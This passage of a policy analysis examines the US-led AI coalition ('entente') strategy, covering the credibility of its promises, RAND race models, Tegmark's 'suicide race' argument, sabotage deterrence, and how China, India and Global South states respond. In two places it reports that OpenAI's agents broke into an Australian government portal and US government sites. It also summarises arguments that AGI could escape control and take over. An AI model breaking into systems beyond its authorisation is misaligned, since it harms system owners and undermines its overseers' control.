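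The stronger the coalition becomes, the less it needs to keep sharing benefits. A country that received benefits under Amodei's 2024 plan has reason to ask why they would continue after the plan had worked. While China competes for customers, the United States has to worry that recipients might switch. If China gave up, recipients would lose that alternative and much of their bargaining power. Continued competition from China may therefore be their best guarantee of benefits, even though the plan they are supporting aims to end it.

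Concern for its reputation would give Washington a reason to keep its promises for a while, since breaking one to Kenya would give Indonesia reason to doubt the others. But that concern lasts only as long as Washington expects to need Indonesia. Fearon makes a related point with the example of two gunslingers who would both prefer peace. The prospect of future dealings does not restrain them, because whoever shoots first may never have to deal with the other again.

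These models leave out some of the coalition's reasons to keep its word. Serving a trained AI model to another country costs little compared with developing it, and paying customers are profitable. Voters and officials may also care about poor countries for moral reasons, as Amodei clearly does. Some partners are also hard to replace. The Netherlands can expect better treatment than most as long as nobody else can make ASML's machines. A poor country that mainly contributes diplomatic support has less assurance that the coalition will keep its promises.

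A rival has even more reason for doubt, since the deal requires it to give up some of its bargaining power. Fearon compares this kind of problem to Finland's position in 1939, when Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland. The Finns refused largely because they thought he would use the islands to press for more. A frontier AI programme is worth far more than those islands, and a government that closed its programme could face new demands it could no longer resist.

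Nuclear weapons would still give China some protection. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that advanced AI is unlikely to remove the mutual threat of nuclear destruction. If he is right, the coalition would still have to treat China with some care after a deal, but most recipients have no comparable deterrent.

### The problem with revocable benefits

The coalition can protect itself by offering benefits that it can withdraw if a recipient misuses a model, sells chips to China or breaks its safety promises. But it could also withdraw them from a recipient that has done nothing wrong, which lowers p. Justen notes in *Sharing the AI Windfall* that benefits which are easy to revoke need more credibility than, say, money already paid.

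Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that global networks often depend on a few central hubs, and that a government with authority over a hub can gather information from its users or deny them access. They call denying access the "chokepoint effect". They tested their argument on the internet and on SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. The provider of a hosted AI model can also gather information from its users or deny them access.

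A government that controls a hub can benefit from it without switching anything off. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence by the bargaining advantage that a position in a network provides. A country whose hospitals and tax offices run on American AI might agree to an unrelated trade demand to keep those services working. C in the inequality can therefore rise after the country has joined, even if every promised benefit arrives.

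The coalition could reduce this fear by extending the terms suggested for the health ministry (a long notice period or the weights of a narrow model) to other services that carry little security risk. It could still keep immediate cut-offs for models with dangerous cyber or biological skills. This would make the economic offer much more believable, but it would not help a country that mainly wants the most capable models, because the coalition most wants to be able to withdraw those.

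### The American record

Recipients will judge the offer partly by how Washington has treated earlier agreements. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, which is close to what an entente would ask of a rival. The United States left the deal in May 2018 under a new president and reimposed its sanctions. *Networks* (2022) quotes an article by Farrell and Newman explaining that many of the penalties applied to foreign companies, including some that may have had no presence in the United States. European allies protested. The sanctions were powerful largely because so many companies depend on the American financial network.

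In November 2019 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Paris climate agreement. The Niskanen Center points out that the agreement was voluntary, so the United States could leave without contractual penalty. Pax Silica's declaration is no more binding than the Paris agreement was.

American AI policy has changed even faster since 2025. When the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule, it also withdrew the larger chip allowance offered to countries that signed an agreement. By June 2026 Washington had approved H200 sales to China and abruptly cut off allied users of Fable 5.

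These reversals did not always hurt other countries. The United Arab Emirates got a far better deal on chips, and Fable 5 was soon available to the public again. Washington has been more unpredictable than consistently unreliable. But a government deciding whether to build its health service around American AI needs predictability, and the chance of better terms does not make up for the risk of later losing access.

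The risk of a reversal grows with each change of government. If each new administration has an 80 percent chance of keeping the deal, the chance that it survives three of them is about 51 percent. That barely meets the requirement in the starting case and falls well short of the 80 percent the state requires when it has a better rival offer. The chance assumed for each administration is only an assumption, but a promise that looks safe under one president may be too weak for a twelve-year investment.

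A single value of p for the United States is also misleading. Access to ordinary commercial models is fairly secure, because American companies want the revenue and will object if their government blocks it. Early access to a frontier cyber model is much less certain. A country would be sensible to count the commercial benefits in full and heavily discount any promise of frontier access.

### Taking the benefits and leaving

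The coalition also has to worry that recipients will break their promises. A recipient could leave with chips and model weights, as O'Keefe fears. It could also follow the formal rules while quietly helping a rival, or agree to pause a secret programme but continue it.

Delivering some benefits in advance helps a distrustful recipient but makes this problem worse. Suppose that in the starting case the coalition delivers 3 of the promised 10 units on signature, and the recipient can keep them whatever happens. Only the other 7 are uncertain, so a state that intends to stay will join if p is at least 0.29, down from 0.5. But once it has the 3 units, the remaining benefits justify continued compliance only if p is at least 0.71. A state that puts p at 0.5 would therefore do best to sign, take the 3 units and leave.

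This is less of a problem when the recipient pays most of its costs at the start. A country that has already replaced its Chinese network equipment cannot get that money back by leaving, so it has less reason to go. But it is also in a weaker position if the coalition stops paying, so each side would like the other to make the irreversible move first.

### What could make the promises credible

**Phased steps** let both sides test each other before they risk much. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that China might pause parts of its AI programme without dismantling them, so that it could restart if the United States broke the deal. This works best if power shifts gradually. Powell discusses a model in which two states avoid war through a series of small concessions, and shows that this can fail when one concession shifts power too much at once. A sudden advance in AI could cause such a shift.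 Even without one, a pause is hard to reverse fully, because AI development elsewhere would continue. If China reopened its laboratories after two years, it would still have lost two years of progress.

**Escrow** has both sides deposit something valuable with a neutral party, which returns it unless one of them breaks the deal. Suppose the coalition deposits money worth 3 units, and the recipient receives it only if the coalition stops paying. The recipient joins at the same low p of 0.29 as with the advance payment, but it gains nothing by leaving early, and the coalition has more to lose by cheating. Escrow therefore looks better than advance payment in theory. In practice, the parties would need someone who could hold a large sum safely and decide who broke the agreement, and Justen presents the idea as speculative. Escrow would also do little to restrain a coalition whose AI had made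 it too rich to care about the deposit.

A treaty would be harder for the next American president to discard than a declaration or a private deal. But it would need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and most treaties allow members to withdraw after giving notice. A long notice period would still help, because it would give recipients time to find other suppliers. A treaty also cannot guarantee that Congress will fund it each year. O'Keefe notes that funding has been a persistent problem for multilateral arms control, and his own scheme would need a large budget.

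A joint institution could check whether each side had kept its promises. This would prevent some honest disputes and make it harder for Washington to invent a violation as an excuse. O'Keefe also suggests that allies may want formal procedures to restrain the "unilateral impulses" of more powerful members. Even if the institution couldn't compel the United States to act, it could be useful, because a public finding that the United States had broken its word would make its offers to other countries less credible. But the institution would lose much of this influence once the coalition stopped needing new members.

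**Hosted capacity** gives the recipient some leverage. If an American company builds an expensive data centre in Abu Dhabi, it will lobby against any decision in Washington that puts the site at risk, and the Emirati government could seize the hardware if relations collapsed. Each side then has something the other values, though the recipient's position weakens over time because it depends on new deliveries of chips. Hosting also works only for countries that can attract such investments, and most of the Global South will have to rely on data centres abroad.

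**Shared decision rights** address the commitment problem most directly because they can limit what the stronger side can do later. Fearon observes that a rising state may benefit from giving away some sources of its new strength if this persuades others not to attack. For this reason, European states that gained territory in earlier periods sometimes let their neighbours make compensating gains. An AI leader could do something similar by giving its partners model weights, a large independent supply of compute or a binding vote over how it uses its most powerful systems.

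The United States is unlikely to offer a vote over frontier development, but it could share the decision to cut off a recipient's access to civilian AI. The coalition might require several members to agree before any cutoff, with an exception for short emergency suspensions in response to serious security threats. Washington would still control what its laboratories build, and a recipient's access would no longer depend on one government. The United States could ignore the vote if it were able to shut down the service alone, so the rule would be much stronger if the members ran the service from data centres in several countries.

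Justen warns that all the usual methods of making promises credible may stop working if one country gets close to a decisive advantage. With enough wealth and new weapons, it could break almost any promise without suffering much for it. Other governments might refuse a deal because they expected this, even if they were wrong. They therefore have good reason to insist on real shares of power early, while the coalition still needs their cooperation and cannot be sure how large its lead will become.

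## How rival states respond

Amodei's 2024 plan ends with China taking the same bargain as everybody else. The reasoning has five steps:

1. The coalition scales up quickly and gains a lead in AI.
2. It turns the lead into military superiority and benefits to share.
3. More and more countries accept, so the adversaries lose customers, suppliers and diplomatic support.
4. The adversaries come to expect that they will lose if they keep competing.
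5. The coalition offers them the same benefits if they stop, and they conclude that they are better off accepting.

The last step is the weakest. A rival might well prefer acceptance to isolation and defeat, but it can also race, build its own supply chain, cut off materials the coalition needs, sabotage the leader, or negotiate as an equal while it still has a strong AI programme. The coalition's offer has to be better for the rival than any of these options, and the joining condition suggests that an offer to a frontier power would have to be very large.

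The "eternal 1991" that Amodei hopes for is also unlikely to appeal to China's leaders. The Soviet Union collapsed soon after its leaders ended the Cold War, and the Chinese Communist Party has long treated that collapse as a warning.

### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, published *The Hopium Wars* within weeks of Amodei's essay. He writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. His argument has four parts:

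1. If the West pursues an entente, China will almost certainly race as well.
2. Both sides will then cut corners on safety in order to win.
3. Developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it or give it goals that people can trust.
4. Whichever side finishes first will therefore lose control of its AGI, and both sides will suffer for it.

Tegmark calls the race to build advanced AI a suicide race because both sides lose if either one finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser.

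Most of the argument depends on the third premise. If nobody can control AGI, the coalition should not build it even if China does nothing. If the coalition can control it, the first two premises describe an ordinary arms race, which is dangerous but has a winner.

Tegmark supports this premise by arguing that most alignment work trains language models not to *say* bad things, rather than not to *want* them. He also expects the first AGI to combine language models with memory, code and other tools, and thinks research on controlling such hybrids has barely started. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan. According to Tegmark, Amodei accepts that smarter-than-human machines could take over and merely predicts that the coalition will keep control.

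Events in 2026 gave the premise some support. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* notes that OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal and several US government sites, and that similar reports about other laboratories followed. These episodes show that leading laboratories cannot yet reliably keep their systems within bounds, although breaking into a website falls far short of overthrowing a government.

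Tegmark's alternative is to develop "tool AI", controllable AI that helps people with specific goals, as fast as possible. Each country would set its own safety standards, as it does for medicines and aircraft. Nobody could deploy AGI, or carry out the riskiest development, without a quantitative safety case. Tegmark thinks the United States and China would both adopt such standards out of self-interest, then harmonise them and press other countries to follow.

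This requires both governments to believe the third premise. A government that thinks it can control AGI would gain by continuing to develop it while the other waited. One reader replied to Tegmark that the winning move is therefore "agreement", which is harder to achieve than a decision not to race.

### The security dilemma

Tegmark asserts his first premise more than he argues for it, but the security dilemma is a standard reason to take it seriously. In the classic account, published by Robert Jervis in 1978, a state that arms itself for protection makes its neighbours feel less safe, so they arm too. The problem is worst when outsiders cannot tell offensive from defensive capabilities, which is often the case with AI. For example, a Chinese official who learns that American companies have used a model to find 10,000 security flaws could think the aim is to fix them or to exploit them.

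Reassurance, the usual remedy for a rival's fear, works when the fear rests on a misunderstanding, but some of the fear here is accurate. Amodei's 2024 essay openly calls for the coalition to seek military superiority and isolate its adversaries, so China could understand the coalition's intentions perfectly and still decide to race.

Some scholars doubt that racing makes war more likely. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that faster AGI development could make the rivalry more stable.

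One reply to Tegmark from defenders of an entente is that China may race to build advanced AI whatever the West does, in which case Western restraint would give up the lead without making anyone safer.

Another argument is that a lead gives a coalition time to work on safety. A coalition that is 12 months ahead could spend six of them on testing and still finish first. Recent estimates suggest a lead of only 4 to 7 months, which would leave much less time for testing. The coalition also cannot use the months it spends on testing to gain military superiority. A lead over China does not give an American company a lead over its American competitors, so the company may be afraid to slow down even when the country could do so without losing its lead.

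The hardest reply to settle is that authoritarian dominance may be a worse risk than loss of control. Either could be permanent. Someone who thinks loss of control is unlikely and a lasting AI-powered dictatorship quite likely will accept some extra risk of the first to reduce the second, while Tegmark puts the odds the other way round. A comment on his essay identifies this disagreement as the crux, probably correctly, but nobody has good estimates of either probability.

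### When a rival should race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) built a small mathematical model of this dispute for RAND in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In the model, two countries make a single, simultaneous choice between baseline development and accelerated development, which is faster but puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them gets AGI first.

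- A is the payoff to the country that gets AGI first.
- B is the payoff to the other country, which benefits from using AGI once it exists.
- x is the chance that a baseline country beats an accelerated one. It is below one half. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance.
- c is the damage that both countries suffer if either of them accelerates.

Suppose the other country sticks to baseline. By accelerating, a country raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, and winning is worth A − B more than losing. It also brings the damage c on both countries. It therefore accelerates if:

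(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

When this holds, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whether or not the other does, but both would be better off if neither accelerated.

If c is larger than the left side, the two countries are in a coordination game. If both choose baseline, neither has a reason to change. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because once one country accelerates, the damage comes anyway, and the other would only reduce its chance of winning by holding back.

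Benefit-sharing raises B, because a country that comes second gets more of what AGI produces. The paper gives no numbers for this, but an example with A = 100, x = 0.3 and c = 10 shows the effect.

| Choices | Payoffs if B = 20 | Payoffs if B = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose baseline | 60 each | 80 each |
| One accelerates | 66 for that country, 34 for the other | 78 for that country, 62 for the other |
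| Both accelerate | 50 each | 70 each |

A country gains 6 by breaking away from mutual restraint when B is 20, but loses 2 when B is 60. Restraint becomes stable once B passes 50. If the benefits come out of the winner's own gains, A falls as B rises, and a transfer of slightly more than 15 is enough to make restraint stable.

With sharing, a country also needs less trust in its rival before it holds back. Under these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival holding back is above (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. This threshold is 80 percent when B is 60 and 40 percent when B is 80.

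Offering to share benefits helps persuade a rival to stop racing, provided the rival believes the offer. If China thought it had only a 50% chance of receiving the extra 40 units, it would value B at 40 and keep racing.

Threatening rivals with military superiority and isolation has the opposite effect. It reduces what the loser can expect, which lowers B and makes winning more important. An entente that promises generous benefits to countries that submit and threatens those that compete is therefore both raising and lowering B.

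Denying chips could still discourage a rival by making the race hopeless. Suppose that, without enough chips, China could only raise its chance of winning from 5 to 10 percent by accelerating. With B at 20, this would gain it 4 units, less than the damage of 10. But this comparison only applies while the coalition holds back. If the coalition is already accelerating, which is a fair reading of "scaling quickly", the damage will occur whatever China does, so China does best to accelerate even if that improves its chances only slightly. On this point the model supports Tegmark.

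The result depends on the assumption that one racing country causes as much damage as two. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two might cause more, in which case China would have some reason to stay out of even a race the coalition had started.

In a second version of the model, the countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress in each round until AGI arrives. Let s be the chance that it does not arrive in a given round, C the return to each country when both choose baseline, and F the return to one that accelerates alone. If each country has to stick to one strategy, mutual restraint is stable when:

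((1 − s)/s) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

If B is 20, the term in square brackets is 6. If s is 0.9, steady development has to yield only about 0.7 more per round than breaking away. If s is 0.5, it has to yield 6 more. Restraint therefore gets harder as AGI seems closer. The coalition can make it easier with benefits it can deliver early, such as chips or access to markets, because these raise C for a rival that holds back. Denying the rival chips in the meantime lowers C.

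In another variant, countries can punish each other for accelerating. If one accelerates even once, both accelerate from then on. This threat can sustain restraint if AGI is far enough away and steady development leaves countries better off than mutual racing. Each side must also be able to detect cheating, so Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification.

The model assumes that the two countries are identical and see the same risks, but the United States and China differ in both respects. The paper notes signs that the United States is more focused on building frontier models, while China may be more focused on spreading them through its economy. If China expects to do nearly as well by coming second, it has less reason to race than the model implies.

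Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, is more pessimistic. He starts from another prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which cooperation brings the highest economic growth but the dominant equilibrium is for each side to sabotage the other. The prospect of "wonder weapons", the option of a preemptive strike and repetition of the game all make things worse. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, find that repetition can support restraint, and this disagreement is a good reason not to treat either model as a forecast. The models do agree about what could make cooperation possible. In Root's model it is the accumulation of shared risks such as misuse and loss of control, which has the same effect as a large c.

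### Sabotage as deterrence

A rival that expects to lose the race, and does not trust the winner, might try to stop the race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds a theory of deterrence on this possibility. It concerns superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. It argues that if one state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

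The theory contradicts the first step of Amodei's plan, in which the coalition builds a commanding lead. Under the theory, China would attack while that lead was still too small to matter much.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims and gives his own estimate of how likely each is, assuming the ones before it:

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
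|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| China responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, slows AI development by six months or more. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but they show how a theory can be unlikely overall even when each step is plausible.

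Rival states could launch cyberattacks on training runs, covertly damage data centres, assassinate researchers, carry out missile strikes, or detonate nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere, which would destroy electronics across the United States. Delaney thinks the milder forms of sabotage are much more likely.

Each claim is open to objection. Against the first, China might trust its nuclear weapons to protect it even from a superintelligent AI. Influential people in China also seem more doubtful than Americans that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence, and they may not see the danger until it is too late to act. Against the second, China may fear American retaliation, or expect to catch up soon after the United States succeeds, particularly if it can steal the model's weights.

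The lack of a clear red line is a more basic difficulty. A nuclear attack is a single event that both sides would recognise, but an AI programme grows gradually. The United States could enlarge its training runs a little at a time without ever giving China an obvious moment to strike. Delaney replies that vague threats can deter too. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead NATO to shoot down a jet, but it is more careful than if it were sure that NATO would not respond. A rival could also start with small attacks that show where its limits are. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the other side reads a small attack as a signal rather than the start of a war.

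On the third claim, the United States might refuse to back down. It could move training into hardened underground sites or spread it over many locations. It might also think China was bluffing.

Sabotage also creates a conflict over security. For MAIM to work, data centres should be far from civilian and military infrastructure, and not so well protected that rivals can neither see inside nor damage them. But O'Keefe and Belfield want states to guard model weights closely. This makes theft and cyberattacks harder, so it might leave a frightened rival with only the more violent options.

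Other RAND researchers would rather reduce the fear that motivates the threat. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. A country that expects to survive its rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack before it happens. That confidence would also reduce the coalition's leverage, because the stick in Amodei's plan works only if adversaries think they can't cope with a superior foe.

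### What China has done

China has so far responded commercially and diplomatically. It has built up its own chip industry around Huawei and SMIC, and in 2026 it held back imports of Nvidia's H200 even though its companies wanted far more American chips than they could get. A government that expected AGI within two years and a winner-take-all outcome would probably have accepted every chip on offer, so Beijing seems to have put long-term independence ahead of speed. This is some evidence against Tegmark's premise that China will race, and against the reply that it will race whatever the West does. The evidence is far from conclusive, because Chinese companies could still train on American chips abroad.

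China's strongest retaliation has been to restrict exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for the magnets in electric motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven of these metals, in response to American tariffs. In October it announced much wider controls, which covered even some foreign-made products containing Chinese rare earths, much as the American foreign direct product rule covers some foreign machines.

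Within weeks the two governments agreed on a truce. China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended a new rule that extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. China had used its export controls to get relief from American ones, which very few other countries could have done. At their summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to extend the truce beyond January, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

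This leverage may not last, because other countries have rare earth deposits and Pax Silica aims to secure minerals as well as chips. But new mines and refineries take years to build. Until they exist, each time the coalition tightens its controls, it puts its own carmakers and arms manufacturers at risk, including those in allied countries that had no say in the decision.

China's open-weight models weaken the third step of Amodei's argument, because a country that can download a good model has less reason to join the coalition, which makes China harder to isolate. They also reduce the profits of American companies that sell similar models. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that in a July speech in Shanghai, Xi urged countries to take advantage of open-source AI and said that AI should not be "a solo performance by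 a single country". The speech was partly a sales pitch, since he was also making an offer to developing countries.

### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026, AI also became part of the two countries' trade negotiations. Officials held the first AI dialogue under that arrangement during a round of talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to establish a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical except for the dialogue's name, which the White House gives as the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing as the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

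Treasury Secretary Bessent described the American aims on 10 November. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he says he expects the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, and wants to prevent misunderstandings between their systems. He also warns against illusions about their differences.

Three days later the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, told American visitors in Beijing that the relationship should rest on respect, fairness and reciprocity. He called for more cooperation on AI and objected to treating too many issues as matters of security, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). These terms imply that China expects to negotiate as an equal, and they are incompatible with a coalition that sets conditions of entry.

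Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Speaking to CNBC, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), he described the agreement as ruling out autonomy for "major military actions", which leaves open what counts as major. Xinhua reports that Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. It is unclear whether officials also held the dialogue session planned for November. On the day of the summit, the two sides had not settled how the incident channel would work.

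Neither side gave up anything important. China accepted no limit on its frontier programme. The United States had just tightened its controls on cloud access, and Bessent said it would continue to restrict sales of advanced chips. At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

The incident channel could still be valuable. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese ministry's systems, as OpenAI's agents broke into other governments' sites, Beijing would urgently need to know whether Washington had ordered it. A quick, believable answer could prevent China from retaliating for an accident. Setting up the channel requires little trust, but China would need a good deal of it to believe what Washington said.

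The talks also make it harder to isolate China. The United States is asking its partners to keep Chinese suppliers out of their networks while it negotiates with China over tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. A partner could reasonably ask why it should bear the expense of separating from China when the United States is not doing the same.

Amodei also changed his emphasis considerably that autumn. His 2024 plan included "scaling quickly", but *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the outside evaluators. The new position addresses some of Tegmark's concern about cutting corners.

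Global cooperation on the pace of AI would have to include China. The coalition would probably want to keep its chip controls during a slowdown, because otherwise China could use the time to catch up. But China would see a request to slow down under those controls as a request to stay behind. A deal acceptable to China would probably have to relax some of the controls or put the same ceiling on both sides' largest training runs, and each side would need a way to check that the other was complying.

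## How the Global South and other non-aligned states respond

In June 2026 Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica. Three weeks later it became a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the Shanghai body through which China hopes to lead international cooperation on AI. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev attended the launch conference and said he appreciated China's leadership, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). So far neither side appears to have made Kazakhstan choose between the two groups.

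In Amodei's 2024 plan for an entente strategy, China becomes isolated as more countries accept the coalition's offer. Kazakhstan is a difficult case for this strategy because it accepted the offer without isolating China or any other country.

### Four responses

A government can join the coalition on whatever terms Washington offers, or hold out for better ones. It can use technology from both the United States and China, for instance by running Chinese models on American chips. It can also build its own AI capacity, alone or with other countries. Many governments combine these responses.

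| Response | What makes it attractive | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Join | A threat from China; dependence on American arms or troops; a government friendly to Washington | Washington changes the terms later |
| Bargain for better terms | Something the coalition wants: capital, spare electricity, minerals or a big market | Washington punishes the state or finds another partner |
| Take from both sides | Heavy trade with both powers; no urgent need for the most restricted chips | One side demands exclusivity |
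| Build or pool capacity | A large home market, engineers and money; voters who distrust foreign suppliers | High cost, and continued dependence on imported chips |

Capital and electricity matter most to a country that wants to host data centres, so the Gulf monarchies could bargain with Washington in a way that most African governments could not. Minerals also give a state some leverage, but less if buyers can find them elsewhere.

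Security ties make a country keener to join but weaken its bargaining position. The Philippines has a serious maritime dispute with China and relies on its American alliance. In the summer of 2026, it and Singapore were the only Southeast Asian signatories of the Pax Silica declaration, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*. The Philippines can't easily turn to China instead, so the United States has less need to offer it generous terms.

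Domestic politics can still be an obstacle. Opponents of the planned industrial hub in the Philippines linked their campaign to protests against Trump's visit in November. In *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing*, Thunberg objects to using labour, land and minerals to serve "imperialist powers".

These differences split the Global South and often divide neighbours. Argentina and Chile joined Pax Silica, the American initiative, while Brazil joined WAICO, the Chinese one. India joined Pax Silica, and Pakistan joined WAICO.

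### What China offers

China set out its offer in July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai and proposed WAICO. The plan supports open-source AI, new digital infrastructure and help for developing countries, and gives the United Nations a central role.

A year later, 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) names Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia among the founders and describes the organisation as an attempt to shape global rules outside the UN system. UN Secretary-General António Guterres nevertheless attended the signing.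 The fullest published list, in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, adds Kenya, Malaysia, South Africa and Senegal. Supercar Blondie is an entertainment site best known for cars, so the less widely reported names should be treated with some caution.

The organisation has promised little so far. At the launch conference Xi pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. Even if China gave all of them to WAICO's other 28 founders, each would get about 36 a year. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that policy specialists at a Brookings Institution dialogue dismissed WAICO as more an exercise in optics than a source of clear commitments. The specialists also said few African countries had taken part, but that looks wrong, because ten of the 29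 founders are African if the published list is right.

Pax Silica's budget is also modest. Tanner and colleagues describe a State Department call for three cooperative agreements, worth $1 million to $50 million each, to pay for a system that would speed up shipments. Several people at the dialogue wondered what the initiative had to offer without a public roadmap.

China's infrastructure finance is more tangible. Huawei built Kenya's national data centre at Konza, outside Nairobi, under a 2019 deal worth about $170 million, with a concessional Chinese loan. Senegal opened a government data centre in 2021 that also used Chinese finance and Huawei equipment. Such loans create dependence too, because they are tied to a Chinese supplier, but they give a government with no data centre a building, equipment and years to pay.

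Open-weight models are probably China's most valuable offer. A study by researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found that Chinese developers accounted for 17 percent of open-model downloads in the year to August 2025, compared with just under 16 percent for American developers. In January 2026 Microsoft estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions.

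Neither figure is a good measure of dependence on China. Download counts are a poor guide to use, because one company can download a model a thousand times while another serves a million customers from a single copy. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and had to estimate DeepSeek's usage from outside the company.

The two figures also describe different kinds of access. In the joining condition, p is close to 1 for a model that a government has downloaded, but not necessarily for DeepSeek's app, which the company can switch off. Access to future weights is also uncertain. Participants in the Brookings dialogue noticed Chinese companies moving towards staged releases under commercial pressure.

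China does not seem to require WAICO members to drop American suppliers. This makes its offer easy to accept, but it also makes the 29 signatures weak evidence of support for China against the United States.

### India

India got its first formal offer in the Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which placed it in the middle group of countries. *Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, explains that countries in this group had to coordinate with American export policy to get more computing power.

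Indian officials and companies disliked the rule. According to the Carnegie Endowment's report on a discussion at an April 2025 summit co-hosted by India's foreign ministry, most Indians tracking the rule thought it would make it harder for American companies to build data centres and develop AI models in India. An executive from an American chip company expected India to exceed the cap of 50,000 chips soon. Outlook Business listed a one-gigawatt data centre planned by Reliance and Nvidia among the projects at risk, and reported that the IT ministry had started talks within the government.

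The Trump administration echoed this complaint when it abandoned the rule. In the announcement quoted in Takshashila Institution's *The AI Diffusion Framework Was Repealed. What Does This Mean For India?* (2025), it objected to "downgrading" dozens of countries to second-tier status. India's objections don't fully explain the decision, because Israel had also complained and American chip companies wanted the rule gone.

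At the AI summit India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026, Prime Minister Narendra Modi came close to rejecting the idea behind an entente (PMIndia, 2026). He said that some countries and companies treat AI as a strategic asset to develop in secret, whereas India thinks it will benefit the world only when people share it. He called for open code, and for data to belong to whoever generates it.

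Eighty-six countries and two international organisations endorsed the summit's declaration, according to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026). The United States and China both supported it. An accompanying charter, which The Week (2026) describes as voluntary, aims to spread affordable access to AI resources. Fortune (2026) reported that the week brought much investment but few binding commitments, which disappointed people who had hoped for an independent path for middle powers.

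India joined Pax Silica at the same summit. Raja Mohan (2026), in *India and the United States*, sees no contradiction between India's diplomacy on global governance and its "hard-nosed focus" on building national capabilities. He argues that no other partner can offer India as much compute, research and private innovation, while the United States wants India's engineers, its market and an alternative to Chinese minerals. Private money may have mattered more than the declaration. Google alone plans to invest $15 billion in an AI hub in Visakhapatnam.

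The deal also followed a wider settlement earlier that month, when Trump announced lower tariffs on Indian goods and said that Modi had agreed to stop buying Russian oil. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had suggested in 2025 that Washington use chips to seek trade concessions and a shift away from Russian energy, so India had reason to see AI as part of a larger negotiation.

The Fable 5 episode then tested India's relationship with the United States. Indian organisations had gained access to Mythos Preview in early June, days before the US government's order shut down the newer models. Later that month India's IT secretary, S. Krishnan, went to Washington to ask how India could rely on American AI. The Tribune's *India seeks assurance from US against abrupt AI technology cutoffs* quoted him as saying, "We can't have abrupt cutoffs."

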